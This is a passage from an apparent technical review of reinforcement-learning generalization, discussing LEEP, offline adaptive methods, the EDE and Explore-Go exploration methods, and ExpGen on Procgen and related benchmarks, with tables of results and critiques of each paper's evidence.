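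Suppose the agent takes the less likely turn at least 10% of the time at every junction, which means its policy entropy there is at least 0.325 nats. Each junction after the first gives it another chance to take a wrong turn. With 20 junctions on the way to an exit, its chance of success per attempt is at most $\tfrac12 \times 0.9^{19}$, or 6.8%, and it needs about 15 attempts on average. As the tree gets deeper, the agent's advantage over a uniformly random one becomes negligible compared with the best policy's.

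The agent needs randomness only at the first junction, where it doesn't know the way. A rule that requires randomness in every state can't make that distinction. The proposition applies to policies with a minimum entropy in every state, however, which is a stricter condition than an entropy bonus. A MaxEnt agent can be nearly deterministic where one action is much more valuable than the others, so how badly it does here depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the entropy coefficient. The general problem remains, because the bonus responds to differences in value, and those don't measure how well the agent knows the environment. (An agent with memory would try one side and then the other, for an average of 1.5 attempts.)

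### Four linked policies

Computing the true posterior over all possible video game levels is hopeless. Ghosh and colleagues therefore approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP, which stands for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP. It works in three steps:

1. Draw several new sets of training levels from the original set, with replacement. If the original has 200 levels and each new set has 200 draws, a set contains about 127 different levels, some of them more than once. Statisticians call this the bootstrap.
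2. Train one policy $\pi_i$ on each set, using PPO.
3. Combine the policies into one, and penalize each policy during training for differing from the combination.

For each action $a$, let $m(a)$ be the highest probability that any of the policies gives it in the current state. The combined policy rescales these numbers to add up to 1, so it chooses $a$ with probability

$$\frac{m(a)}{\sum_b m(b)}.$$

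Suppose that, in a given state, three of four policies always go left and the fourth always goes right. The combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas an average of the four would go left 75% of the time. (If the true probabilities were 75% and 25%, the square-root rule would give 63% and 37%.) In states where all four policies always take the same action, the combined policy is deterministic. LEEP can therefore be random in some states and deterministic in others, which a minimum entropy requirement doesn't allow.

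Ghosh and colleagues justify the penalty by proving a lower bound on the combined policy's return, averaged over the sampled environments. The bound is the average return of the individual policies in their own environments, minus a term that grows with their KL divergence from the combined policy. If the penalty is large enough, jointly optimizing all the policies gives the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments.

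The theory motivates LEEP but doesn't guarantee that it works, because the practical algorithm is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. With rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem requires a penalty weight in the thousands, but LEEP uses a weight of 1. It also penalizes the divergence itself instead of its square root and uses a simplified gradient. Rahme (2022), who co-invented LEEP, acknowledges the simplified gradient in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*.

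### LEEP on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies on Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, games in which earlier work had found large generalization gaps. They trained on 200 levels in the easy setting and compared LEEP with PPO, using an entropy bonus in both. The four policies together received as much experience as the single PPO agent, and each received as many updates. Averaged over five runs, LEEP had a smaller generalization gap in all four games. Ghosh and colleagues report that its test returns were clearly higher in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and similar but less variable in BigFish.

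Rahme lists the test returns after 25 million steps, along with those of an agent with memory:

| Method | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 1.68 ± 0.33 |
| PPO with memory | 5.25 ± 0.50 | 2.83 ± 1.04 | 2.74 ± 1.10 | 1.57 ± 0.30 |
| LEEP | 6.53 ± 0.12 | 3.73 ± 0.45 | 4.16 ± 0.42 | 1.69 ± 0.18 |

At this point in training, the improvement is convincing only in Maze. In Dodgeball the two methods are practically tied. LEEP scores higher than PPO in Heist, but Keshari measured an average score of 3.15 for random play in that game, so even LEEP had learned little that helped on new levels.

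With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. These results fit the theory, since fewer levels leave more uncertainty and make a confident policy riskier.

Memory helps an agent only if the agent has practiced using it while uncertain. Rahme trained a recurrent network to identify the current training level from the episode so far, then gave the network's internal representation to the policy. The network identified the level with over 99% accuracy, but the policy did no better on new levels than ordinary PPO. During training, the agent had no uncertainty for its memory to resolve. Similarly, an agent that has memorized every training picture in the guessing task never makes a mistake in training, so it never learns what to do after one.

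Ghosh and colleagues also removed parts of LEEP to see which ones mattered. In Maze, training four policies without the penalty worked better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and so did combining the policies by averaging. Distral, a similar method designed for learning several tasks at once, sped up training but didn't improve results on new levels.

In Rahme's figures, the ensemble looks less reliable on its own. Without the penalty, it scored above PPO in Maze (5.78) and Heist (3.3), but below it in BigFish (1.57 against 3.89) and Dodgeball (0.65 against 1.68). Each policy had only a quarter of the experience, and the penalty probably helps by letting the policies learn from one another. Some of LEEP's benefit may therefore come from this sharing rather than from better handling of uncertainty.

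In Maze, ensembles of one, two, four and eight policies scored 5.11, 5.85, 6.53 and 6.91. This increase is consistent with more samples approximating the posterior better. However, each policy received the same number of updates regardless of ensemble size, so larger ensembles also received more training in total.

It is also unclear how much LEEP gains from being more random at test time, since sampling actions instead of taking the greedy ones can by itself change Procgen scores considerably. Comparing sampled and greedy actions for the combined policy would help answer this. Some later methods instead use disagreement within an ensemble as a signal that the agent should explore.

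### A wrong prior and a crude posterior

The square-root policy depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose an overconfident agent gives the three labels probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001 when the correct ones are still 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. Its square-root policy then needs 4.8 guesses on average, which is worse than guessing uniformly. An elimination agent with the same faulty beliefs needs only 1.29, because it uses only the order of the labels, which is correct. At least in this task, memory makes the agent much less dependent on well-calibrated probabilities.

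LEEP's estimate of uncertainty is crude, as its paper acknowledges. It uses a handful of samples, all from the same 200 levels. The policies can disagree about a situation that appears in only some of their training sets, but if every training level has the same misleading feature, resampling the levels won't reveal it. In CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right, four policies could all learn to run right. If the coin were somewhere else at test time, their agreement would wrongly suggest that running right was correct.

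The choice of prior also determines what counts as generalizing well. A policy that is Bayes-optimal under one prior can be poor under another, and Proposition 5.1 doesn't help choose between priors. The robustness theorems are similar in that their guarantees depend on the robust set, but this theory needs a probability for each possible environment, not just a list of them.

### Tests with fixed datasets

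Most later work that builds on the epistemic POMDP concerns offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't gather more before deployment. The usual, conservative approach keeps the agent close to what the data cover. In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue that the agent should instead learn to change its behavior as it finds out more.

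One of their examples is a room with four doors, three of them locked. A picture indicates which door is unlocked, but the agent must classify it correctly. A conservative memoryless agent that misreads the picture pushes against the same locked door for the whole episode, as the DQN agent repeats its wrong label.

They also show how much the agent has to remember. The best policy needs only the current state and, for each possible environment, the ratio

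$$b(\mathcal M) = \frac{P(\mathcal M\,|\,\text{episode so far}, D)}{P(\mathcal M\,|\,D)}.$$

In the three-label example, if the agent first guesses the most likely label and is wrong, this ratio becomes 0 for every labeling rule that agrees with the guess and 21/5, or 4.2, for all the others. The agent can forget everything else about the episode. Since tracking every possible environment is impractical, the algorithm uses an ensemble of value estimates, and its reported results on offline benchmarks are favorable.

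Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) carried out a larger test in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They begin with a two-armed bandit whose dataset contains only pulls of the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A conservative agent, with a strong enough penalty for uncertainty, always pulls the first arm. An agent with memory, trained on an ensemble of guesses about the second arm, tries that arm briefly at test time and then keeps the better one. The agent with memory gets slightly less reward than the conservative agent when the second arm is worse, and clearly more when it is better.

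The same approach is harder to apply to robots. Ni and colleagues name three difficulties: the agent overestimates the value of actions missing from the data, errors in its learned model of the environment accumulate over time, and the agent has to learn what to remember over long periods. Earlier methods based on the same theory often dealt with these problems by becoming conservative again. In their method, NEUBAY, the agent practices in the learned models for long stretches, typically 64 to 512 steps, and stops when the models' predictions differ too much. Versions that practiced for only a few steps failed because they badly overestimated values.

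Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well overall as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. On realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. This pattern supports the theory better than the overall average does, because adapting should help most when the data leave out good actions. With high-quality data, there is less to discover, and testing alternatives reduces reward.

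These experiments test whether an agent can adapt to gaps in its data about one environment, not whether it can play new levels. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) includes a small test closer to the original question. Its agent produces sequences of three symbols, starting from a prompt of 0 or 1 in training and 2 at test time. An agent trained in the standard way memorized the training answers and failed on the new prompt. An agent trained to adapt to several hypotheses about which sequences earn a reward did better in both training and testing. It improved further when its hypotheses included only sequences that repeat a single symbol, which was the correct pattern, so part of its success came from the researchers' knowledge of the answer.

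## Exploring more widely during training: EDE and Explore-Go

Ghosh and colleagues took an agent's training data as given and looked for the best way to act on it. But most reinforcement learning agents collect their own data, so they can also reduce their uncertainty in advance by exploring more during training. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argue that exploration is key to how well agents handle new environments. Their first example uses a small table of values instead of a neural network, so the agent can't succeed just by noticing that a new situation resembles an old one.

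### One grid, two starting corners

The agent moves up, down, left or right on a 5-by-5 grid. In training it always starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the top right corner. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of -0.04, and episodes last at most 250 moves. At test time the agent starts in the bottom left corner, and everything else stays the same. The best possible return is 1.88 from the training corner, which is four moves from the goal, and 1.72 from the test corner, which is eight moves away.

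Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each square. After the agent takes action $a$ in square $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in square $s'$, the estimate changes as follows:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here η is the learning rate, which shrinks during training, and γ is 0.9. One version explores with epsilon-greedy noise. The other picks the action with the highest value of

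$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in square $s$, and $c$ controls how much it explores. This is an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. An action's bonus shrinks as the agent repeats it, so neglected actions eventually look best.

The researchers tried ten settings of each version, with 100 runs per setting, and kept the setting with the highest average test return. During testing, the agents acted greedily. Both versions quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, UCB reliably found the best route, while epsilon-greedy did much worse on average and varied widely between runs, even with its best setting. That setting was ε = 0.9, the highest value they tried, which made the agent move randomly 90% of the time during training.

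### Accurate values off the usual route

Each Q-learning update changes only the value of the action the agent just took, so information about the goal spreads backward one move at a time, and only through squares the agent visits. The agent needs good values only in the top row to do well from the training corner.

Once an epsilon-greedy agent has learned that route, it seldom goes far from it. With ε = 0.1, the chance of four random downward moves in a row is about 4 in 10 million. The agent's value estimates for the lower rows may therefore change little after its early exploration. A high ε sends the agent there more often but doesn't direct it to the actions it has tried least.

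Inaccurate value estimates in the lower rows don't hurt performance in training, but the test starts there. In the bottom left corner, the correct moves (up and right) are worth 0.75, and walking into a wall is worth 0.63. An error of just over 0.11 can therefore make walking into the wall look better. A greedy agent then does so for all 250 moves and gets a return of −10.

UCB keeps returning to neglected actions even after it knows the best route. At the best setting, $c = 45$, the bonus was very large compared with the rewards. After 10,000 steps, an action the agent had taken 100 times would still have a bonus of about 13.7. The agent must have spent much of its training evening out how often it tried each action. A state-entropy bonus also encourages broad coverage, but the UCB agent stops exploring at test time and takes the best route it knows.

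To support this explanation, Jiang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Li and colleagues on how long Q-learning needs to estimate every value to within an error of δ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of steps is

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\delta^2} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of time that the agent spends on its least-visited combination of state and action, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how long it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. If the agent visits its most neglected combination half as often, it needs twice as many steps. Values along the usual route can become accurate much sooner. The result assumes a fixed exploration policy and a task that never ends, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't predict the scores in the grid.

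Other changes to the algorithm also helped, though less than UCB. Sarsa(λ), which updates the values along a whole route at once, did better than Q-learning with the same epsilon-greedy exploration, and so did a policy-gradient method with an entropy bonus. The slow spread of reward information therefore seems to contribute to epsilon-greedy Q-learning's failure, along with where it explores.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a test in which they changed the dynamics instead of the starting corner. The agent trained in a 7-by-7 grid without wind. At test time, a gust pushed it two squares down with probability 0.4. UCB again did better than epsilon-greedy, although the returns of all the methods were lower and more variable.

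### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Counting visits is impractical in games like those in Procgen, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Jiang and colleagues' method, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), instead encourages the agent to try actions whose values have high epistemic uncertainty.

But some uncertainty about returns, called aleatoric uncertainty, remains no matter how much data the agent collects. In a contextual MDP, for example, two levels can look the same at some moment and still lead to different returns. An agent that explores wherever returns are unpredictable may keep going back to such situations without learning anything.

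EDE's neural network has five output heads on top of shared layers that process the image. For every action, each head predicts a whole distribution of returns in the form of 200 quantiles. Let $\theta_{ij}(s,a)$ be quantile $j$ according to head $i$, let $\bar\theta_j(s,a)$ be its average over the $M$ heads, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the average of everything. With $N$ quantiles, the two uncertainties are

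$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i,j}\big(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j\big)^2, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac1N\sum_j\big(\bar\theta_j - Q\big)^2.$$

The first measures how much the heads disagree, and the second measures how spread out the returns are according to their combined prediction. They add up to the variance of all $MN$ predictions. (The paper calls this total the variance of $Q$ across the heads, but that is usually much smaller, because each head's $Q$ averages away the spread of its own quantiles.)

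For example, suppose there are two heads and two quantiles, and two actions both have an average value of 5. For action A, both heads predict 0 and 10, so the aleatoric variance is 25 and the epistemic variance is 0. For action B, one head predicts 4 and 4 and the other predicts 6 and 6, so the aleatoric variance is 0 and the epistemic variance is 1. A rule based on total uncertainty would explore A, although the heads already agree about it, while EDE explores B.

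The heads' predictions differ because the heads start from different random weights and train on different batches of experience. Similar predictions are therefore only a rough sign that the agent has enough data. During each update, only one randomly chosen head adjusts the shared layers, which keeps those layers from learning faster than the heads.

To collect data, EDE picks the action with the highest value of

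$$Q(s,a) + \varphi_k\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a).$$

In Procgen, EDE plays 64 copies of the game in parallel, and each copy $k$ has its own exploration coefficient $\varphi_k$, ranging from about 18 down to 0.5. Jiang and colleagues call this temporally equalized exploration (TEE). The agent keeps exploring in some copies and mostly plays well in others, so the training data keep including unusual states. LEEP also trains an ensemble, but it turns the ensemble's disagreement into random behavior on new levels, whereas EDE uses it to choose training data.

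### EDE's results on Procgen and Crafter

Jiang and colleagues trained EDE on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps, with five runs per game. They compared it with QR-DQN, which also learns quantiles of the return but explores with epsilon-greedy noise. On test levels, EDE's median normalized score was almost three times QR-DQN's, and its average over the middle half of the scores was more than twice as high. These results put EDE among the best methods of 2023 and made it the first method based purely on action values to reach that level on Procgen. Its mean over all scores was about even with that of IDAAC, a leading method built on PPO.

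The averages hide large differences between games:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, held-out | EDE, training | EDE, held-out | IDAAC, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 | 18.5 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 37.0 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 3.2 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 23.3 |
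| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

EDE had a higher held-out average than PPO in eight of the 16 games and a lower one in the other eight. It beat IDAAC in five. The comparison with IDAAC somewhat understates EDE's performance, because IDAAC used different settings for each game, while Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on BigFish.

EDE's held-out scores in Miner and Heist are below those of Keshari's random agent. EDE may have got stuck in loops, which can happen when an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and probably happened to Keshari's greedy PPO agents. This is hard to check because Jiang and colleagues don't specify whether EDE took occasional random actions during its Procgen tests.

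They suggest instead that value-based methods struggle with games that require long-term planning. This explanation fits Miner, where EDE also failed on the training levels. It fits Heist less well, because EDE averaged 7.2 on the training levels there, so it must have learned to find keys and open locks in the right order.

The second benchmark was Crafter, an open-world survival game. It generates a new world for every episode, so it has no separate training and test levels, but an agent still has to apply what it learned in one world to the next. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow (the value-based agent it builds on), 4.6% for PPO and 10.0% for DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game. LSTM-SPCNN, a specialized network with about a hundred times as many parameters, scored 12.1%.

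Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement over Rainbow to exploration and write that they changed nothing else. However, their appendix lists a larger batch size, a different way of representing return distributions and the removal of prioritized replay, which trains the agent more often on surprising experience. Exploration probably accounts for much of the improvement, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

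### Which parts of EDE mattered

The Procgen ablations are better evidence. QR-DQN's test scores improved with UCB exploration based on epistemic uncertainty, and improved further with TEE as well. TEE without the uncertainty estimate helped less than UCB alone.

The kind of uncertainty used for exploration mattered a great deal. Bootstrapped DQN and an ensemble of ordinary DQN networks with UCB, which both explore using total uncertainty, did worse than DQN with epsilon-greedy noise, even though both are competitive on Atari. When Jiang and colleagues ran QR-DQN with total uncertainty in place of epistemic uncertainty, both training and test scores fell.

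Repeating the same random action for several steps takes the agent farther from its usual route than independent random actions would, but it improved QR-DQN only slightly. NoisyNet, which learns how much noise to add to the network's weights, was the best of the alternatives to EDE but still performed clearly worse than it.

EDE's main practical drawback is slower training. With five heads, each training step took about 2.5 times as long as with QR-DQN. Three heads seemed to work as well as five, but Jiang and colleagues checked this with only one run on each of eight games.

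### Levels that the agent could have reached

In the grid example, unlike in Procgen, the agent could have walked to the test corner at any time during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, call a test task reachable if some sequence of actions could have brought the agent to the task's starting state during training. An agent that has learned the best action in every reachable state will solve every reachable task, even if it has only memorized those actions.

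A new Procgen level is normally unreachable, because the player can't change one level's walls and background into another's. Jiang and colleagues' grid argument therefore doesn't directly apply, but they suggest that a neural network may represent similar states in similar ways, so accurate values in one level can still help in another.

An earlier paper from Weltevrede's group, *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), tested both kinds of task. The agent trained from 40 starting states, and the longer its exploration took to fade, the more varied its stored experience was. More varied experience hardly changed its training performance, but it did better on 40 new reachable starting states and on 40 unreachable ones, which had a layout it had never seen.

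Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues explain the second result with a cross-shaped grid. The goal is at the center, and each of four training levels has a different background color and starts the agent at the tip of a different arm. An agent that always takes the shortest path sees each color in only one arm, so it can get a perfect score by learning to move one way when the background is blue and another when it is green, without using its position.

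If the agent also enters the other arms, it sees every position with every color. Color then no longer predicts the best action, so the network has to use position. This works like data augmentation, in which developers train a network on altered copies of its data, such as recolored images, so that it learns to ignore irrelevant details. Here the agent produces the extra examples itself by exploring.

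In tests with a white background, ordinary PPO often failed despite an almost perfect training score. Agents that had explored the other arms did much better. Both kinds of agent used an entropy coefficient of 0.01, so a standard entropy bonus was not enough to stop PPO from relying on color.

### Explore first, then train

Explore-Go, the method behind those better results, changes how each training episode begins:

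1. Draw a number of steps $k$ at random between 0 and a maximum $K$.
2. Explore for $k$ steps, ignoring the task's reward.
3. Treat the state where exploration ends as the start of the episode, and let the main agent play from there.
4. Train the main agent only on what happens after that point.

At test time, the agent plays from the beginning without an exploration phase. Explore-Go changes only the range of states the main agent starts from in training, so it also works with PPO, which needs data from its current policy. EDE's parallel copies act differently from the policy they are training, so EDE needs a method that can learn from data generated by other policies.

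Explore-Go had mixed results on Procgen. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues trained PPO on 200 levels of each game, with and without an exploration phase of up to 200 steps, and ran each version five times. Explore-Go made no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games. It seemed to help in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot and to hurt slightly in Chaser and Ninja.

In the three games where the exploration phase seemed to help, other objects move on their own, so the agent can reach a new situation without exploring well. In the other games, the exploration may not have produced useful starting states. The lost training data may also have mattered, since the main agent learned nothing from the exploration phase, which lasted 100 steps on average, about as long as a typical episode of CoinRun.

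Explore-Go did better on the tasks in a later paper, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. Most of these tasks require the agent to reach a particular place or position:

| Task | What changed at test time | Result with Explore-Go |
|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms, a grid of connected rooms | Doorways, goal and starting position | Better with both DQN and PPO |
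| ViZDoom, a first-person maze | 14 possible goal locations instead of 4 | Better |
| Two simulated control tasks, from joint data | Starting pose and target | Slightly better with SAC, possibly by chance |
| The same control tasks, from images | Starting pose and target | Clearly better in at least one of the two |

The paper leaves out Procgen, so these results don't resolve the earlier difficulties there. It also acknowledges choosing tasks where generalizing is hard but exploring is not. Explore-Go may need an environment that is easy to explore.

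### Why wider exploration helps

The simplest explanation is that agents that explore better also learn their training levels better, and some of this improvement carries over to held-out levels. EDE's Procgen scores largely fit this explanation. In BigFish, EDE beat PPO by 18.3 points on training levels and 18.4 on held-out levels, so the generalization gap hardly changed. Across the 16 games, EDE's gap was smaller than PPO's in seven, larger in seven and equal in two. Jiang and colleagues also found that, among seven earlier methods, those with better training scores had better test scores in many games.

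But gains in training scores don't always carry over to held-out scores. In Climber, EDE's training average was 3.1 higher than PPO's, but its held-out average was only 0.1 higher. EDE and PPO differ in more than exploration, so comparing EDE's training and held-out scores with QR-DQN's would be more informative.

Explore-Go shows that an agent can generalize better without scoring higher in training. In Four Rooms, it lowered PPO's training performance but raised its performance in new layouts. The exploration steps counted toward the total in the comparison, so PPO with Explore-Go had less data to train on. In another experiment, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues added a small share of random moves to DQN's stored experience. DQN's training score hardly changed, but it did slightly better in new layouts. These results support the idea that varied data act like data augmentation.

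The extra data can also be misleading. When an agent learns from an unusual move, it relies on its estimate of what happens next, which may be poor in a rarely visited state. In the Four Rooms experiment, the random moves increased the average error of DQN's values. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues therefore argue that extra states help most if the agent also learns their values accurately. In Explore-Go, the main agent continues from each unusual state toward the goal, so it learns that state's value.

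To test this idea, they gave DQN a version of TEE based on visit counts. This agent explored more of the Four Rooms environment than Explore-Go did, but its values were less accurate and it did worse in new layouts. Adding the data from Explore-Go's exploration phase to its training also made its values less accurate and its test performance worse. Both results support the argument, although the researchers acknowledge that the comparisons don't fully separate the effects of variety and accuracy. The first comparison also didn't test EDE as a whole, because it left out the ensemble and its uncertainty estimate.

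Exploration could also teach an agent to recover from its mistakes. On a new level, an agent will sometimes reach a situation that a good player would have avoided. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of BigFish, where the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. In training, the quickest way to eat is to go straight up, and an agent that tries nothing else learns only to go up. On the test level, that route leads to a large fish. An agent that had also tried a longer route in training would recognize a position along the way and turn toward a smaller fish.

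The small examples show that both mechanisms can work. In the windy grid, the agent stores a separate value for every square, so it can't learn to ignore irrelevant details. It benefits instead from having learned what to do in the squares where the wind pushes it. In the cross-shaped grid, the test starts from familiar positions against a new color, so an agent that ignores the color has nothing to recover from.

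The larger benchmarks don't show whether exploration helps by teaching agents to recover or by giving them more varied data, because starting from unusual positions does both. Researchers could test this by placing trained agents off their usual route in both familiar and new levels. If exploration mainly taught recovery, it should help in familiar levels too.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether value-based agents score poorly in training because they can't observe which level they are playing, a form of the hidden information in the epistemic POMDP. Giving the network the identity of the current training level didn't improve its training scores. Hidden information is therefore an unlikely cause of poor training scores, but the experiment doesn't show how much it matters on new levels.

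### From varied data to a real robot

*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) uses state entropy to collect training data for a four-legged robot. The agent trains in simulation without a task reward, learning a family of policies and a model of which states each policy tends to visit. When someone later specifies a reward, such as one for walking at a certain speed, the agent calculates which policy should earn the most reward, without further training.

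This works only if the training data include the relevant movements. When the agent explored by choosing policies at random, it collected little data on high-speed movement and learned to drag its feet. Penalizing foot sliding and jerky movements reduced the dragging but made exploration worse, probably because a robot that stands still avoids the penalties.

The researchers' method, FB-MEBE, keeps the penalties and sends the robot toward rare states. It estimates the density $q(s)$ of stored states, looking only at horizontal velocity for walking tasks and only at body tilt for orientation tasks. It then picks a stored state as the next goal with a probability proportional to

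$$\big(q(s)+\epsilon\big)^{-\beta},$$

where ε is a small constant and β is 2. Ignoring ε, a stored state from a region with a tenth of the density gets 100 times the weight. The agent has only a tenth as many stored states from that region, so it picks the region as a whole ten times as often. It chooses 80% of its exploration policies this way and the rest at random.

In simulation, FB-MEBE produced the most varied behavior of the methods tested and had the highest average return over 17 walking tasks, with the clearest advantage at high speeds. On orientation tasks, it did about as well as a version that sampled stored states uniformly (β = 0), but learned more slowly. It did better at large tilts and worse at small ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that it trained too much on extreme positions, when random exploration already covered the common ones well.

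The trained agent also controlled a real robot, a Unitree Go2, without further training. The robot followed joystick commands and could walk forward with its body pitched at 15 degrees. However, Hu and colleagues report no measurements from the real robot and didn't try the other exploration methods on it. They had also varied friction and mass in the simulator and added noise to the sensor readings, which prepares an agent for differences between simulation and reality. The simulations are good evidence that entropy-driven exploration can help with new rewards, but the robot demonstration doesn't show whether exploration also helped with the change from simulated to real physics.

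## Exploring at test time when an ensemble disagrees: ExpGen

EDE and Explore-Go explore only during training, whereas ExpGen also explores at test time. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, developed it mainly for games like Procgen's Maze, where methods that worked well elsewhere had barely improved on PPO. They first show that an agent can memorize mazes even when it can't see them.

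### Memorizing invisible mazes

The researchers hid the walls and the cheese, so the agent saw only its own position. Its network had a memory, so it could still learn about a maze by trying to move and checking whether its position changed. After training on 128 mazes, it solved 85% of them. On new mazes it did no better than it had before training, when it moved at random.

The agent had learned to recognize the training mazes. Each move it attempts gives it the answer to one yes-or-no question about the maze, and seven well-chosen questions are enough to tell 128 mazes apart. Once the agent knows which maze it is in, it can follow a memorized route.

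Many methods for Procgen aim for invariance, meaning that the agent ignores features that vary between levels but don't matter, such as colors and backgrounds. The hidden mazes have no such features, and the agent still overfitted, so invariance in what an agent sees doesn't prevent memorization. The agent could have used a general strategy, such as following the wall on one side, but training favored memorized routes because they are faster.

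In the ordinary, visible Maze, the best route depends on the layout, so the agent can't ignore the differences between levels. This may explain why the gains from IDAAC, which trains its policy to ignore cues such as how far the episode has progressed, vary between games. IDAAC averaged 18.5 on held-out levels of BigFish, compared with 2.9 for PPO, but both methods scored 5.6 in Maze.

### A policy that tours the level

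Zisselman and colleagues also trained agents with no task reward, only a bonus for state entropy. (They call the result a "maxEnt policy", but it doesn't involve the policy-entropy bonus of MaxEnt RL.) They used the nearest-neighbor estimate, comparing a shrunken version of each image with earlier images from the same episode. The agent therefore does best by visiting as much of the level as it can in a single episode, which is easier if it remembers where it has been. It also learns to avoid the cheese, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the bonuses.

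After training on 200 levels, these agents lost much less of their score on new levels than agents trained on the task reward did:

| Game | Gap with task reward | Gap with exploration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Jumper | 27.5% | 8.5% |
| Miner | 13.1% | 4.3% |

(The gaps are percentages of the training score, averaged over four runs.)

The exploration gap was smaller than the task-reward gap in every Procgen game except Ninja, though the exact figures are less certain. In Maze, the exploration gap ranged from 7.7% to 19.7% depending on which neighbor the bonus used. For Miner, the ten-run averages elsewhere in the paper imply a task-reward gap of 31%.

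Earlier work, such as *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021), had already shown that exploration policies can transfer to unseen environments. Zisselman and colleagues believe they were the first to observe this for policies trained to maximize state entropy, without further training on the new levels.

### Comparing gaps in two rewards

A percentage gap depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The exploration reward is the logarithm of a distance between images, so measuring pixel brightness on a scale ten times as large adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the reward at every step. The percentage gap then shrinks, although the agent behaves as before.

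An agent also earns some exploration reward by moving aimlessly. Suppose a trained agent scores 100 on training levels and 98.3 on new ones. It has lost 3.4% of its gain over random play if a random agent would score 50 on both, but 17% if a random agent would score 90.

Keshari recommends measuring such a baseline on both sets of levels. In his longer Heist runs, the agents' entire advantage over random play disappeared on new levels, although the 57% gap alone would suggest partial transfer.

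Zisselman and colleagues don't report a random baseline for the exploration reward, but they did compare their agent with a hand-written program that explores mazes by following the wall. In Maze, the agent with memory reached over 90% of the program's score and covered everything reachable in about 70% of levels. The small gap therefore isn't due to the agent exploring badly everywhere. The two percentages still aren't on a common scale, and a better test is whether the exploration policy helps an agent solve new levels.

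### Why exploration might be harder to memorize

Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a task reward leads to one specific behavior per level, which a network can memorize, while exploration is more varied. They also argue that an exploration policy contains no information about the rewards in the training levels and that, by a theorem from learning theory, a policy generalizes well if it contains little information about its training data.

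The second argument doesn't quite fit the paper's own agent, which avoids the cheese, so its behavior does depend on where the cheese is. The policy could also memorize a separate tour for each maze. It may not need to, because following walls requires looking only at the nearest cells and the same rule works in every maze, whereas the shortest path to the cheese depends on the whole layout.

Adding memory helped the exploration agents but made the reward-trained agents overfit more in Maze and Jumper, so memory alone doesn't account for the difference.

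The same group later found a similar effect in people's behavior. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) asked 20 volunteers to play Maze twice, once normally and once with everything hidden except the mouse's immediate surroundings. They then trained networks to imitate the recorded moves, but always showed the networks the full image. With 2,000 games from 100 levels, the network that imitated the "blindfolded" players scored 6.37 on new levels, compared with 3.35 for the one that imitated players with a full view. Blindfolded games were longer, but giving the full-view network slightly more steps than the blindfolded one only raised its score to 3.65.

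The researchers also proved an upper bound on how much return the imitating network loses on new tasks. One term in it is proportional to

$$\sqrt{I/m},$$

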